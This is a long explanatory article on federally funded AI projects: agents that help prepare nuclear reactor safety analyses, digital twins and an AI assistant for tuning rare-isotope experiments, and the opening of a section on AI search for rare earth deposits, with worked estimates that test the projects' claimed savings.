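Liu's group has also worked on agents for other engineering software. AutoFLUKA, an earlier system, writes and runs simulations of radiation passing through matter. *Automating Data-Driven Modeling and Analysis for Engineering Applications* (2025) describes agents that build models from data. Liu also co-wrote *An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (2025), in which a language model interprets sensor readings for an operator. SHIELD is the most ambitious of these projects because it has to turn an analysis into a document that a regulator might read.

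### The tests at Oklo and Westinghouse

The first test will be on safety analyses of sodium-cooled fast reactors at Oklo. Oklo's Aurora design uses metal fuel and draws on the Experimental Breeder Reactor II, which ran in Idaho from 1964 to 1994, according to Nuclear Engineering International. A fast reactor sustains its chain reaction with neutrons that have not been slowed down, unlike a water-cooled reactor. Liquid sodium removes heat well without slowing the neutrons much.

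The design is presumably Aurora, although neither the university nor the Institute of Data Science names it. SAM is the most likely code for this test because Argonne is SHIELD's national laboratory partner, two Argonne researchers co-wrote AutoSAM, and two of the four AutoSAM cases involve liquid sodium while a third is a molten salt reactor. The partners have not published how they will divide the work, but Argonne would most naturally contribute SAM, experience with sodium reactors and people who can judge whether the results are right.

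SHIELD comes rather late for the first Aurora plant, which Oklo is building at Idaho National Laboratory. Nuclear News' *Oklo secures DOE PDSA approval* (2026) reports that DOE approved the plant's preliminary safety analysis in June, the third of four steps towards authorisation. SHIELD could still help with the final analysis, later plants or a commercial licence from the NRC. Oklo's reactor in Texas, which reached a self-sustaining chain reaction in August, is a separate isotope test reactor, as World Nuclear News' *US test reactor cleared for operations* (2026) explains.

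Westinghouse offers a different kind of test. Texas A&M University describes the reactor type as "the large light-water plants being deployed today", which suggests the company's AP1000. Here SHIELD will work on thermal-structural analysis, which calculates how heat stresses metal parts. Metal expands as it warms, and if something prevents it from expanding, stress builds up. For a bar held rigidly at both ends, the stress is

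σ = E α ΔT

where E is the stiffness of the metal, α is the fraction by which it expands per degree and ΔT is the change in temperature. For ordinary steel, with E at 200 gigapascals and α at 12 millionths per degree, a rise of 50 degrees gives 120 megapascals. That is roughly half the stress at which mild steel starts to deform permanently.

Real components have complicated shapes and heat up unevenly, so engineers often calculate the temperatures in one program and pass them to another that calculates the stresses. SHIELD should make this kind of handover easier. The handover is also a good test of whether the method works with other codes, since Abulawi and colleagues demonstrated AutoSAM only with SAM and expect other codes to need new instructions and checks. In July 2025, Westinghouse announced AI work with Google to make building its reactors an "efficient, repeatable process", according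 to Axios' *AI-nuclear partnership aims to streamline licensing* (2025).

### Can it save 30 percent?

Liu's team expects SHIELD to cut the time spent on repetitive tasks by at least 50 percent and the overall time for safety analysis and licensing work by roughly 30 percent. The team has yet to test the system with the two companies.

The two numbers are connected. If r is the share of the total time that goes on repetitive tasks, s is the fraction of that time SHIELD saves, and k is the extra time people spend checking its work, as a share of the original total, then

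overall saving = r × s − k

| Repetitive share (r) | Cut in repetitive work (s) | Extra checking (k) | Overall saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | none | 30% |
| 60% | 50% | 10% | 20% |
| 40% | 50% | none | 20% |
| 40% | 50% | 10% | 10% |
| 40% | 75% | none | 30% |

Halving the repetitive work therefore saves 30 percent of the total only if that work takes up 60 percent of it and nobody spends extra time on checking. The 60 percent share is plausible, given how much copying and reconciling engineers do. It is less plausible that checking will take no extra time, because the project requires engineers to approve every important step. But the team forecasts a cut of "at least" 50 percent in the repetitive work, and a larger cut could make up for the time spent checking.

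Other tests have produced much larger savings on narrower tasks. The Department of Energy (2026) reported in March that an AI tool from Everstar had turned a DOE safety analysis for a generic gas-cooled reactor into 208 pages of NRC licensing text in one day, a job that would typically take a team four to six weeks. An expert reviewed the text and praised its rigour. A DOE spokesperson told Nuclear News that the reviewer considered it "consistent with what would be expected of a Revision 0 document" (*The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing*, 2026).

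Revision 0 is the first issue of a document, which engineers normally expect to revise. DOE's comparison also leaves out the time the expert spent on the review. And the tool started from a finished safety analysis, whereas much of SHIELD's work is producing one. The Everstar result supports the forecast of 50 percent for repetitive tasks better than the overall forecast of 30 percent.

The Argonne and Idaho study's estimate is closer to SHIELD's. Dave and colleagues modelled the cost of answering 4,000 NRC questions, with AI helping inside each organisation but people still handling the exchanges between them. Most of the cost comes from complex engineering questions. For these, they assumed that 25 percent of the labour goes into the exchanges and that AI could do 40 percent of the rest, which would save 30 percent of the labour (0.75 × 0.40). Across all types of question, the estimated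 saving is 28 percent, with a range of 17 to 38 percent.

The agreement with Liu's forecast is encouraging but weak evidence, because Dave and colleagues chose the automation rates based on studies of consultants and programmers and did not measure them in reactor licensing. Oklo or Westinghouse could run a direct test by having comparable engineers do the same analysis with and without SHIELD and counting all the hours spent on checking and correction. Nine months should be enough for a small version of this test.

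### Plausible errors and hurried approval

Some critics want to keep AI out of nuclear licensing. The AI Now Institute's *Ban the Use of AI in the Nuclear-Energy Permitting Process* argues that generative AI makes mistakes more likely, citing research on how often language models give inaccurate answers. In a longer report for the institute, Guerra and Khlaaf add that AI companies are investing in the nuclear firms they want to buy power from, which may create conflicts of interest. Westinghouse's plans are among the proposals that worry them.

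The concern about mistakes is serious because the worst errors would be plausible. If an agent enters a pipe as 1.2 metres long instead of 1.5, the file is still valid and the simulation still produces a smooth curve. AutoSAM uses fixed rules to look for missing sections and physically implausible values, and it leaves some calculations to ordinary software. These checks catch many errors, but to find this one, someone would have to compare the number with the drawing.

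The intermediate file makes that comparison fairly easy, but the engineer gets to review it before the agent writes the final SAM file. AutoSAM's instructions for that later step tell the agent to fill in any missing boundary conditions and solver settings using good engineering practice. The agent is supposed to label its assumptions, but an engineer who approves the intermediate file and doesn't read the final one could miss them. SHIELD should probably ask for approval again when the agent adds them.

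AI would not necessarily make safety analyses less reliable overall. People also make mistakes when they copy hundreds of values by hand, and Abulawi and colleagues call the existing process error-prone. Stephen Streiffer, the director of Oak Ridge, told Axios that AI can help both the regulator and the builder find gaps in a safety analysis, with people doing the final validation. Neither side has compared the error rates of engineers working with and without the AI for this kind of work, which would settle the matter.

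Human approval could also become a formality. A reviewer who has seen fifty correct files may not read the next one closely, especially if drafts arrive faster than before. In the model by Dave and colleagues, specialists can review three answers per day to the most novel questions, so a batch of 252 takes 84 days. A company under pressure to finish sooner might be tempted to shorten the reviews or give them to less experienced staff. The developers of the structural engineering system consider it an advantage that non-experts can guide the analysis without fully understanding how it works, but for a reactor that would be a weakness.

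An investigator could use SHIELD's log to find out who approved what, but not how carefully they checked it. The team could measure this by planting errors in some of the files and counting how many the engineers catch. If they catch very few, requiring human approval adds little safety, and the time saved on checking is not a real saving.

### Whether faster analysis means faster licensing

Another objection is that preparing the analysis may not be what delays a reactor. NRC staff spent six months, from September 2025 to March 2026, auditing material for Oklo's report on its design criteria, which is one part of the groundwork. World Nuclear News' *Licensing of US pilot SMRs advances* reports that the NRC has since approved that report. Commercial projects also go through hearings, which SHIELD would not shorten, though the NRC made them more flexible in *Increased Flexibility in the Mandatory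 Hearing Process*, a rule it published in April 2026.

Dave and colleagues estimate that a fully manual review takes 42 months, and that AI tools inside each organisation would cut this to 21. Making those tools better at drafting would not shorten the schedule further. For the most novel questions, an AI system can draft an answer in six hours, but the physics simulation behind it takes 15 days. Specialists then have to review the answer, and it takes another 30 days to pass through the formal channel between the company and the regulator. These delays add up because some questions depend on the answers to others, in chains of up to six.

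They propose a protocol that would let the applicant's AI agents answer the regulator's agents directly on routine matters, with people approving the important steps. This would bring the total down to 15 months. They designed the protocol, so they have an interest in the result. In a talk to industry, *AI Application for Accelerating NRC Licensing Reviews*, Dave (2026) compared the estimated cost under the protocol, $28 million, with the $500 million NuScale spent. The paper's own baseline for the same work is $89 million, so the saving is much smaller, though still impressive.

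Even so, the study is fairly encouraging for SHIELD, because the 42 months are cut in half if both sides use AI, even with no change in how they communicate. SHIELD could also help when a design changes during the review. NuScale redesigned valves in its emergency cooling system partway through, and much work had to be repeated. If engineers can rebuild a model from updated documents in hours, such changes should lead to less repeated work.

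A May 2025 executive order directed the NRC to complete reviews of new reactors within 18 months. If the NRC meets that deadline, the company's own preparation will take up a larger share of the total time, and a tool that shortens this preparation will matter more than it would have for NuScale.

### The regulator's position

The NRC favours AI but has moved cautiously. Its chief data officer, Basia Sall, told FedScoop (2026) in March that the agency was taking "small steps" because adopting AI too quickly would have set it back. The NRC's September 2025 strategic plan lists possible uses of AI in its own work, including reviewing licence renewals and advanced reactors similar to ones it has already approved.

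The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) says on its web page *Super Intelligence* (2026), last updated in November, that AI can strengthen its review of complex applications. (A September executive order told agencies to call the technology "super intelligence".) The page does not forbid companies from using AI to prepare applications or set conditions for its use. The NRC was still discussing regulatory and technical questions about AI in the nuclear industry at a public workshop on 15 September.

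For now, Oklo or Westinghouse would have to defend an analysis made with SHIELD much as they would any other. Quality assurance rules already require companies to control their designs and tests. Dave and colleagues staged a mock review that suggests how these rules could apply to AI tools. Their regulator agent asked about software that monitors a sodium system for faults and found that its validation reports were unfinished and had not been independently reviewed for quality. It then drafted a formal request for the missing documents, for a human reviewer to approve. SHIELD's developers should expect similar questions about their own software and have only nine months to prepare answers.

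### How SHIELD compares with Prometheus

Prometheus, Idaho National Laboratory's $60 million project, is a far larger attempt at the same problem, and it went straight to Phase II. Nuclear Engineering International reports that it has 32 partners, including Nvidia, Amazon Web Services and the reactor developers X-energy, TerraPower and Oklo. Companies have committed more than $200 million, including $10 million from X-energy, whose gas-cooled Xe-100 reactor will be the project's main technical platform.

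| | SHIELD | Prometheus |
|---|---|---|
| Federal funding | $500,000 to $750,000 | $60 million |
| Duration | Nine months | Three years |
| Scope | Safety analysis and licensing documents | Design, licensing, manufacturing, construction and operation |
| AI models | Open-source, on partners' own systems | Frontier models, with DOE supercomputers |
| Forecast for design or licensing work | About 30 percent less time | Ten times faster |

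Prometheus will have separate AI agents for engineering, licensing, construction and plant operations. Argonne National Laboratory, a partner in both projects, says the engineering agents will pass design changes between disciplines, and the licensing agents will use past regulatory decisions to help review new designs. Argonne also says the Prometheus team has already cut the time for one kind of engineering analysis from days to hours, but it does not describe the analysis.

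Prometheus has much bolder targets. It aims to make design and licensing ten times faster and manufacturing three times faster, and to halve the overall time to deploy a reactor. A tenfold speed-up saves 90 percent of the time and a threefold one saves 67 percent. Design, licensing and manufacturing would therefore have to take up at least 56 percent of the total for these two improvements to halve it, and closer to 75 percent if most of that time is manufacturing. The rest is largely construction, which Prometheus also aims to improve.

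SHIELD's forecast of 30 percent less time, or about 1.4 times the speed, is more modest than DOE's goal for its nuclear topic, which is to speed up deployment at least twofold. But SHIELD's forecast is easier to test because it concerns specific tasks at two companies that know how long those tasks take now. If SHIELD succeeds, Oklo and Argonne could pass it on to Prometheus, though Prometheus has at least 80 times as much federal money and may have built a similar tool by then.

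## Running nuclear physics experiments with digital twins

Jonas Karthein's project also keeps people in charge of the AI, but its AI would help run a live experiment, where a bad setting wastes time that can cost thousands of dollars an hour. Karthein works at the Texas A&M Cyclotron Institute, which has its own particle accelerators. The team is building digital twins for experiments on rare isotopes. A digital twin is a computer model of a particular machine, kept up to date with that machine's measurements. If the twins work, physicists should spend less time adjusting equipment and more time collecting data.

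### Rare isotopes, traps and lasers

Isotopes of an element have the same number of protons but different numbers of neutrons. Rare isotopes have too many or too few neutrons to be stable. The ones in these experiments last for fractions of a second, so an accelerator has to make them while the experiment runs, often in tiny numbers. Physicists want to measure them partly because stars and stellar explosions build heavy elements through such nuclei.

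An ion trap holds charged atoms or molecules in a vacuum with electric and magnetic fields. In a common type, the Penning trap, a weak electric field works together with a magnetic field of several tesla, as *Opportunities for Fundamental Physics Research with Radioactive Molecules* (2023) explains. Leaving the electric field aside, an ion circles in the magnetic field at the frequency

f = qB / (2πm)

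where q is the ion's charge, B the strength of the magnetic field and m the ion's mass. Measuring the frequency therefore amounts to weighing the ion. A singly charged caesium-133 ion in a 7-tesla field goes round about 808,000 times a second. If the field drifts by one part in a million and nobody notices, the calculated mass is also wrong by one part in a million, and good traps aim to do much better than that.

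Laser spectroscopy relies on the fact that atoms absorb light only at particular frequencies. The spin, size and magnetism of the nucleus shift those frequencies slightly, so a precise enough map of them gives the properties of the nucleus. Pastrana Cruz, Wilkins and colleagues (2026), in *CREMA*, describe how this works in Ronald Garcia Ruiz's laboratory at MIT, where Karthein was a postdoctoral researcher:

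1. A trap filled with argon gas cools the ions and releases them in bunches lasting just over a microsecond.
2. A voltage of 10,000 or 15,000 volts accelerates each bunch.
3. The ions pass through hot sodium or potassium vapour and pick up an electron, which makes them neutral atoms.
4. Laser pulses travel alongside the atoms for about a metre. If the laser has the right frequency, the atoms absorb its light, and a second, more powerful pulse then knocks an electron off them.
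5. An electric field steers these new ions into a counter.

Plotting the count against the laser frequency gives the spectrum. An atom that misses the laser beam adds nothing to the spectrum, so the atom and laser beams have to overlap closely along the whole metre. In the MIT group's tests with stable caesium, the counter registered fewer than one ion per bunch even when the signal was strongest.

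### Why tuning uses up beam time

A single machine may have well over 20 settings, such as voltages, gas pressures and laser tunings, and all of them can drift. According to Texas A&M University, getting them right depends heavily on the intuition of a few senior experts. Beam time costs from many hundreds of dollars to more than $10,000 an hour, and the team can use hours of it tuning by hand before recording any real data. Berkeley Lab (2026) reports that aligning the beam can take tens of minutes to hours each day on small accelerators, and longer on large ones.

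Physicists already do as much preparation as they can without the beam. Pastrana Cruz and colleagues write that they built their setup away from any shared accelerator because developing a laser scheme and working out its sources of error can take months. A digital twin can therefore save only the beam time that experiments still spend on tuning.

Trying every combination of settings is hopeless. With just three values for each of 20 settings, there are

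3²⁰ = 3,486,784,401

combinations. At ten seconds per trial, a realistic pace for an automated system, testing them all would take about 1,100 years. Three values per setting is also very coarse for a voltage that may need to be right to within a few volts.

Adjusting one setting at a time is much quicker but often stalls before reaching the best settings, because they affect each other. If an operator changes the voltage that focuses the beam, the best steering voltage further down the line changes too. The MIT beamline has 17 independently adjustable voltages, and Pastrana Cruz and colleagues concluded that manual tuning alone could not explore them efficiently.

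They turned to simulation, which uses no beam time, but each run of their software takes about 20 minutes. A computer running one simulation at a time, day and night, would complete fewer than 20,000 in nine months.

### A fast model and an assistant

Karthein's solution to the slow simulations is a fast model, called a surrogate, that learns the physics of the apparatus and finds good settings in seconds. Physicists usually build a surrogate by running the detailed simulation for a limited number of settings and fitting a statistical model or a neural network to the results. The fitted model then predicts what other settings would do, and measurements from the real machine correct its errors. A surrogate becomes a digital twin when the machine's measurements update the model and the settings found with the model are sent back to the machine.

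The team has not published its surrogate, but related work is under way. *A Differentiable Surrogate for Loss-Dominated Ion Beam Transport* (2026) acknowledges Genesis Mission funding, MIT computing and discussions with Karthein, and its code is public. "Differentiable" means a computer can calculate how a small change in each voltage would alter the predicted beam, and therefore which way to adjust each one. The simulation software for the MIT beamline can't do this calculation. The paper also acknowledges a Genesis project called FastSims, so it may well come from a different award than Karthein's.

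The other part of the system is an AI assistant that reads the machine's sensors, logbooks and manuals. It suggests adjustments, flags problems early and gives a confidence level for each recommendation. If the pressure in a trap rose slowly, for instance, the assistant might find a logbook entry from three years earlier in which the same pattern came before a pump failure. Karthein also sees it as a way to pass on some of the senior experts' knowledge to new graduate students.

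The assistant will always work under human supervision, despite the word "autonomous" in the project's title. In this focus area, the Department of Energy asked for AI that gives advice, and also for AI that automates control functions, detects faults and predicts equipment failures at large and small accelerators.

Two existing systems show how such an assistant could work. *ORION* (Lopez-Caceres, 2026) describes one that a different group at Argonne is developing. A numerical optimiser chooses the voltages. A language model, helped by a document search, makes only higher-level decisions, such as when to move on to the next section of the beamline and where the optimiser should start. This split seems sensible because language models are much better at using old notes than at searching through numbers. The model is small enough to run on a laptop without an internet connection, so the machine's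 data stay in the laboratory. Lopez-Caceres reports live tests on three beamline sections.

*Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Multistage Physics Experiments at a Large-Scale User Facility* (Hellert, Bertwistle and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI assistant that ran a whole measurement at the Advanced Light Source, Berkeley's X-ray facility. The task was to move a set of magnets back and forth and record how the beam's size changed. The assistant found the channels it needed among the more than 230,000 in the control system, looked up three days of past values, wrote the control script and plotted the results. An operator had to approve anything that would change the machine.

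Hellert and colleagues estimate that preparation time fell by a factor of about 100, from several hours to a few minutes. The measurement still took about an hour. If writing the script by hand takes four hours, the whole job shrinks from five hours to a little over one. That is still a very good result, but the overall speedup is nearly a factor of five.

### Learning from a handful of measurements

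Most modern AI needs far more data than these experiments can provide. Karthein says a precision experiment runs only a few hundred campaigns in its lifetime, each producing a handful of datasets.

The standard way to tune with so little data is Bayesian optimisation, which uses every measurement so far to choose the next one. Karthein's team has not said whether it will use this method, but it is a likely choice for at least part of the new system. Karthein wrote Bayesian software for ISOLTRAP, a mass spectrometer at CERN, but it was for analysing data rather than choosing settings. The starting voltages for the MIT beamline came from an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly combines and varies the best settings found so far.

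It usually starts from a Gaussian process, a statistical model which assumes that similar settings give similar results. For each untested setting, the Gaussian process gives a predicted result and an uncertainty. Take a single voltage that affects the transmission, the share of ions that make it through the machine. Before measuring anything, a physicist expects about 50 percent, give or take 20 percentage points. A formula called the kernel sets how closely the results at two voltages x and x′ are related:

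k(x, x′) = 20² × exp(−(x − x′)² / (2 × 10²))

With this kernel, results 10 volts apart have a correlation of 0.61, and results 40 volts apart are practically unrelated. After some measurements, the prediction for a new voltage x has the mean and variance

μ(x) = m + kᵀ K⁻¹ (y − m)

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − kᵀ K⁻¹ k

Here m is the initial expectation of 50 percent and y is the list of measured results. The list k holds the kernel values between x and each measured voltage, and the table K holds the kernel values between the measured voltages. For noisy measurements, one adds the noise variance to each diagonal entry of K.

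The optimiser then needs a rule for choosing what to try next. One popular rule is expected improvement, which Hassan, Shelbaya and colleagues (2026), in *Operational Accelerator Tuning via Model-Coupled Optics and Bayesian Steering*, write as

EI(x) = E[max(f(x) − f* − ξ, 0)]

where E means the average over what the model considers possible, f(x) is the unknown result at x, f* is the best result so far and ξ is a margin that encourages exploration. If ξ is zero, this works out as

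EI(x) = (μ − f*) Φ(z) + σ φ(z), with z = (μ − f*) / σ

where φ is the standard bell curve and Φ is the area under it to the left of z.

Suppose the physicist has measured a transmission of 60 percent at 100 volts and 40 percent at 120 volts, with negligible noise. The formulas give these values for four voltages the physicist might try next:

| Voltage | Predicted transmission | Uncertainty (σ) | Expected improvement |
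|---|---|---|---|
| 60 V | 50.0% | 20.0 points | 4.0 points |
| 90 V | 56.9% | 15.8 points | 4.9 points |
| 98 V | 60.3% | 3.9 points | 1.7 points |
| 110 V | 50.0% | 11.9 points | 1.3 points |

The prediction is highest at 98 volts, but testing it would gain little because a nearby voltage has already been tested. At 90 volts the prediction is slightly lower, but the result could be much better, so the optimiser would try 90 next, add the result to its data and recalculate.

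The same formulas work for 20 settings, but the optimiser then needs many more measurements before its predictions are useful. As a rule of thumb, Hassan and colleagues suggest at least 2d + 1 initial samples for d settings, or 41 for 20 settings. This is a good reason to combine the method with a physical model, which can fix some settings in advance.

### How well AI tuning has worked so far

Hassan and colleagues tested this combination at TRIUMF, Canada's particle accelerator centre in Vancouver. Part of its accelerator line has eight magnets that focus the beam and six that steer it. In one method, a Bayesian optimiser tuned all 14. In the other, a digital twin calculated the settings for the focusing magnets and the optimiser tuned only the six steering magnets. They ran each method six times on each of three beams.

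| Beam | Optimiser alone: steps | Optimiser alone: transmission | With digital twin: steps | With digital twin: transmission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxygen-16 | 139 | 80.3% | 25 | 94.6% |
| Helium-4 | 174 | 4.7% | 29 | 98.5% |
| Lithium-7 | 120 | 90.7% | 28 | 94.7% |

The twin cut the number of steps by a factor of four to six. The helium figure is a little misleading, because the optimiser alone hardly got any beam through, and runs that made no progress count as having taken the maximum number of steps. But that failure is also a strong argument for the twin. An optimiser without good starting settings may spend a whole shift searching a 14-dimensional space for them, whereas the twin's results were good for every beam and varied little between runs.

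Karthein's prediction that the search for settings will take seconds instead of hours is realistic for the calculation but probably too optimistic for the whole tuning process. In the experiment, TRIUMF's twin calculated settings for a comparable stretch of the machine in two or three seconds. The steering then took 25 to 29 adjustments on the real machine, which would take four or five minutes at ten seconds each.

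The comparison at TRIUMF was between two automatic methods, and automated tuning looks less impressive when compared with human operators. Lopez-Caceres and Santiago-Gonzalez (2025), in *AI-Assisted Transport of Radioactive Ion Beams*, used Bayesian optimisation on a radioactive beamline at Argonne with about 200 variables. They split it into sections with two to nine controls each and tuned it without a digital twin or earlier data. Tuning typically took about 15 minutes per section and reached a total transmission of about 50 percent, much the same as an expert achieves. The system needs less of an expert's attention, which is valuable when few people have the skill, but it doesn't save beam time. *Bayesian Optimization for Ion Beam Centroid Correction* (2025), which covers earlier work at TRIUMF, also found automated steering comparable to that of human operators.

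Miskovich, Montes and colleagues (2022) reported an older but better result in *Online Bayesian Optimization for a Recoil Mass Separator*. They tuned a beam at FRIB, Michigan State's rare isotope facility, at least three times faster than by hand. The benefit seems to depend a lot on how good the manual tuning was.

All of these tests involved getting a beam through a machine. Karthein's team also has to deal with lasers and gas pressures, for which there is less evidence. Those may well be harder, since a laser can drift for reasons unrelated to the beam.

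### Nine months on two testbeds

In Phase I the team will build a proof of concept on two university machines, Karthein's ion trap at Texas A&M and Garcia Ruiz's laser spectroscopy setup at MIT. Texas A&M University describes the roles as follows:

| Researcher | Institution | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Jonas Karthein | Texas A&M | Project leader; hardware integration and tests on the ion trap |
| Ronald Garcia Ruiz | MIT | Physics of the surrogate model and tests on the laser setup |
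| Ahmed Attia | Argonne | AI development |
| Sven Leyffer | Argonne | Scaling up on high-performance computers |
| Abhishek Roy | Texas A&M, statistics | Virtual twin of the hardware, with Attia and Leyffer |
| Dan Melconian | Texas A&M, physics | Leader of the intended Phase II site at Texas A&M |
| Bernhard Maass | Argonne | Leader of the intended Phase II site at Argonne |
| Kei Minamisono | FRIB | Leader of the intended Phase II site at FRIB |

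Garcia Ruiz will be busy, since MIT also lists him as the leader of a separate Genesis project on quantum sensing.

The MIT testbed is almost certainly CREMA, described by Pastrana Cruz and colleagues, because CREMA does laser spectroscopy and mirrors an experiment at FRIB. It is ready for use. Its first measurements, on stable caesium, agreed with published values to within one standard deviation. The setup still lacked a voltage scanner, which would let the team vary the speed of the beam instead of the frequency of the laser.

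The ion trap may be further behind. The Karthein Lab describes its facility at Texas A&M for studying radioactive molecules as "underway", and a photograph in the university's July article shows a beamline still being set up. If the trap for this project is part of that facility, the team would have to finish building the machine and its digital twin at the same time. Engineers could then measure the machine thoroughly while they put it together, but they wouldn't have much time for testing.

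The CREMA testbed can run on stable atoms from its own source, so mistakes don't use up accelerator time. The team can detune it on purpose and start again as often as it likes.

Karthein and Garcia Ruiz plan to demonstrate the twin running by itself at an event on each campus. This would show that the system works, but not that it is faster than a person, and DOE wants Phase I teams to measure what the AI adds. A simple test would be to set the machine to the same bad settings several times, have an experienced physicist and the AI system each retune it, and compare the time taken and the signal strength. At TRIUMF, six runs per method were enough to reveal a large difference.

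### From a replica to the real machine

Texas A&M University says the testbeds are "exact replicas" of the machines intended for Phase II, so the algorithms can transfer directly. Pastrana Cruz and colleagues write more cautiously that CREMA mirrors the architecture of FRIB's laser experiment so that schemes and tools developed at MIT can move to FRIB.

Two machines built to the same design still differ. At TRIUMF, Hassan and colleagues could calculate the focusing from theory but not the steering, because they did not know exactly where the beam started. Slightly misaligned parts, a settling floor and stray fields had shifted the beam. Such errors vary from machine to machine, so a twin trained at MIT contains no information about those at FRIB.

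The general physics should transfer fairly well, but each site will have to learn its own corrections. The TRIUMF results suggest this is manageable, since steering took fewer than 30 steps once the focusing was right. The replicas could save a lot of work even if they are not exact.

Rare isotopes make each of those steps slower. Counting N ions gives a rate with a relative error of about 1/√N, so measuring the rate to within 10 percent requires 100 ions. A stable source that delivers 1,000 ions a second provides them in a tenth of a second. If only one ion arrives per second, the count takes 100 seconds, and 27 steps take 45 minutes. Operators can do some of the tuning with a stronger, stable beam first, but those settings may not suit the rare one.

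The assistant's stated confidence may be the hardest part to get right. About 90 percent of the recommendations it makes with 90 percent confidence should turn out to be correct. After 50 such recommendations, a perfectly calibrated assistant could easily have been right anywhere from 82 to 98 percent of the time, so 50 are too few to distinguish it from a somewhat overconfident one. Even 50 comparable recommendations are a lot for experiments that yield a handful of datasets per campaign, although the testbeds could supply more.

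The uncertainty from a Gaussian process is reliable only if the model's assumptions hold. The example above assumed that results change smoothly over about 10 volts. If they really change over 3 volts, the model will understate the uncertainty between measurements. Drift causes a similar problem. A measurement from the morning may no longer hold in the afternoon, but a model that ignores time will treat old and new measurements as equally good. TRIUMF's optimiser, for example, does not monitor fluctuations in the ion source. A language model can also write "90 percent confident" without having calculated anything. It is probably safest for the assistant to report the uncertainty from the numerical model and to give no percentage when it is relying on a logbook.

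A mistake made with high confidence can waste more time than the tuning it replaces would have taken. At the Advanced Light Source, any loss of beam stops dozens of experiments for at least half an hour. TRIUMF guards against such mistakes with limits on each device that the optimiser cannot override, an automatic beam block if something trips, and a switch that lets the operator stop the algorithm at once. Karthein's team would do well to copy these protections, because they work even if the confidence figures are inaccurate.

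### Would it recover $15 million a year?

Karthein forecasts that the approach will recover beam time worth more than $15 million a year, about 20 times an initial investment of roughly $750,000, if half of the "15-plus" precision nuclear physics facilities in the United States adopt it. The university's article doesn't list the facilities or show the calculation, but it gives enough numbers for a rough check.

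Half of 15 facilities is 7.5, so each would have to recover beam time worth $2 million a year. The number of hours depends on the price per hour. For comparison, Lopez-Caceres and Santiago-Gonzalez give about 2,500 beam hours a year for their facility at Argonne.

| Price of an hour of beam | Hours each facility must recover per year | Share of 2,500 hours |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 200 | 8% |
| $5,000 | 400 | 16% |
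| $1,000 | 2,000 | 80% |
| $500 | 4,000 | 160% |

The claim is plausible at $10,000 an hour. A total of 2,500 hours is about 104 full days of beam, so saving two hours of tuning a day would be enough. At $1,000 an hour, the same saving would be worth only about $210,000 a year per facility, or $1.6 million for all of them. The claim would therefore hold only if most of the facilities that adopt the system were near the top of the price range, and the article doesn't specify where most of them fall.

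The 20-fold return also leaves out most of the cost. Phase I pays for a proof of concept on two testbeds. A system that works at Argonne, FRIB and Texas A&M would need Phase II, which DOE estimates would cost $6 million to $15 million over three years, at three to five times the Phase I rate of spending. Adding that to the $750,000 for Phase I lowers the yearly return from 20 times the investment to between about one and just over two times. This would still be excellent for a research project, since the savings would continue every year.

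Each facility would then have to connect the software to its control system, build a model of its own machine, check that the setup is safe and update it whenever the equipment changes. The team plans to release its core tools as open-source software, which would spare other laboratories a licence fee and let them start from working code. They would still need people with time to adapt it, and experts who understand these machines are already in short supply.

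Recovered beam time gives physicists more data for the same budget. It doesn't save money, because the accelerator costs about as much to run during tuning as during data collection. The value of the extra hours depends on how the physicists use them. A few more hours could be worth far more than they cost if a nucleus is so rare that the experiment would otherwise end before it had a clear signal.

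Some of the savings may come from other projects. FRIB leads its own Phase I project with Argonne, which will build digital twins of the accelerators and separators that deliver rare isotopes to experiments, starting with a 120-metre section of FRIB's accelerator. Karthein's twins would take over where the beam reaches the experiment. The two should work well together, but if a run at FRIB starts three hours early, only part of that saving will be due to Karthein's system.

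## Searching for rare earth deposits in Texas and the Southwest

Nicholas Perez's team also has too little data, and more measurements would only partly help. The team wants to use AI to find places in Texas, the Colorado Mineral Belt and the rest of the Southwest that may have rare earth deposits. A model has to learn from known deposits, and the region has very few.

### What rare earths are and how rock concentrates them

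The rare earth elements are the 15 lanthanides, which make up one row of the periodic table, plus scandium and yttrium. Light lanthanides, such as lanthanum and neodymium, come earlier in the row than heavy ones, such as terbium and dysprosium. The strongest permanent magnets combine neodymium with iron and boron, and a little dysprosium or terbium helps them stay magnetic when hot.

The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains in *Rare Earth Elements and U.S. Supply Chains* that rare earth elements are not especially rare in the Earth's crust. However, few rocks contain enough of them to mine. Even a high-grade deposit is usually less than 10 percent rare earths by weight.

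Cooling magma does much of the concentrating. Rare earths fit poorly into the crystals of most common minerals, so they tend to stay in the liquid while the rest of the magma solidifies around it. In the simplest model, the enrichment is

C / C₀ = F^(D − 1)

where C₀ is the element's concentration in the original magma, C is its concentration in the remaining liquid, F is the fraction still liquid, and D is the concentration in the crystals divided by that in the liquid. If D is 0.1 and only 5 percent of the magma is still liquid, that liquid is about 15 times richer in the element than the original magma. Real magmas are messier, and hot fluids can move the elements again later.

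Geologists look especially at carbonatites, which are igneous rocks made mostly of carbonate minerals, and at peralkaline rocks, which are high in sodium and potassium relative to aluminium. Rare earth minerals often contain thorium or uranium. These elements make processing more expensive, but they also make some deposits easier to find because they give off gamma rays that instruments on aircraft can detect.

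### How much the United States imports

The United States mined about 51,000 tonnes of rare earths in 2025, measured as oxides, according to the US Geological Survey (USGS) *Mineral Commodity Summaries* (2026). That was 13 percent of world output, while China mined 69 percent. China's share is larger in later stages of the supply chain, where the Congressional Research Service estimates that it does about 90 percent of the world's rare earth processing and makes about 94 percent of rare earth magnets.

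The United States is actually a net exporter of rare earth concentrate, the partly processed ore. It depends on imports for the compounds and metals that manufacturers use:

| | United States, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Rare earths mined, in concentrates | 51,000 tonnes |
| Compounds and metals produced | 8,900 tonnes |
| Compounds and metals consumed | 27,000 tonnes |
| Net import reliance, compounds and metals | 67% |
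| Net import reliance, heavy rare earths | 100% |

The market for heavy rare earths is tiny by weight. *Rare Earths (Heavy)* (Johnston, 2026) puts US imports of their compounds and metals at about 100 tonnes in 2025. But terbium oxide cost about $1,010 a kilogram that year, compared with $1 for lanthanum oxide. All the terbium the US imported between 2021 and 2024 came from China, which put export controls on several heavy rare earths, including terbium and dysprosium, in April 2025.

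US reserves of 1.9 million tonnes would last 37 years at the 2025 rate of mining, so the country seems to need processing plants and heavy rare earths more than it needs ore in general. A deposit rich in heavy rare earths could be much more valuable than another deposit of mostly light ones, which would do little to reduce imports unless someone also built plants to process the ore.

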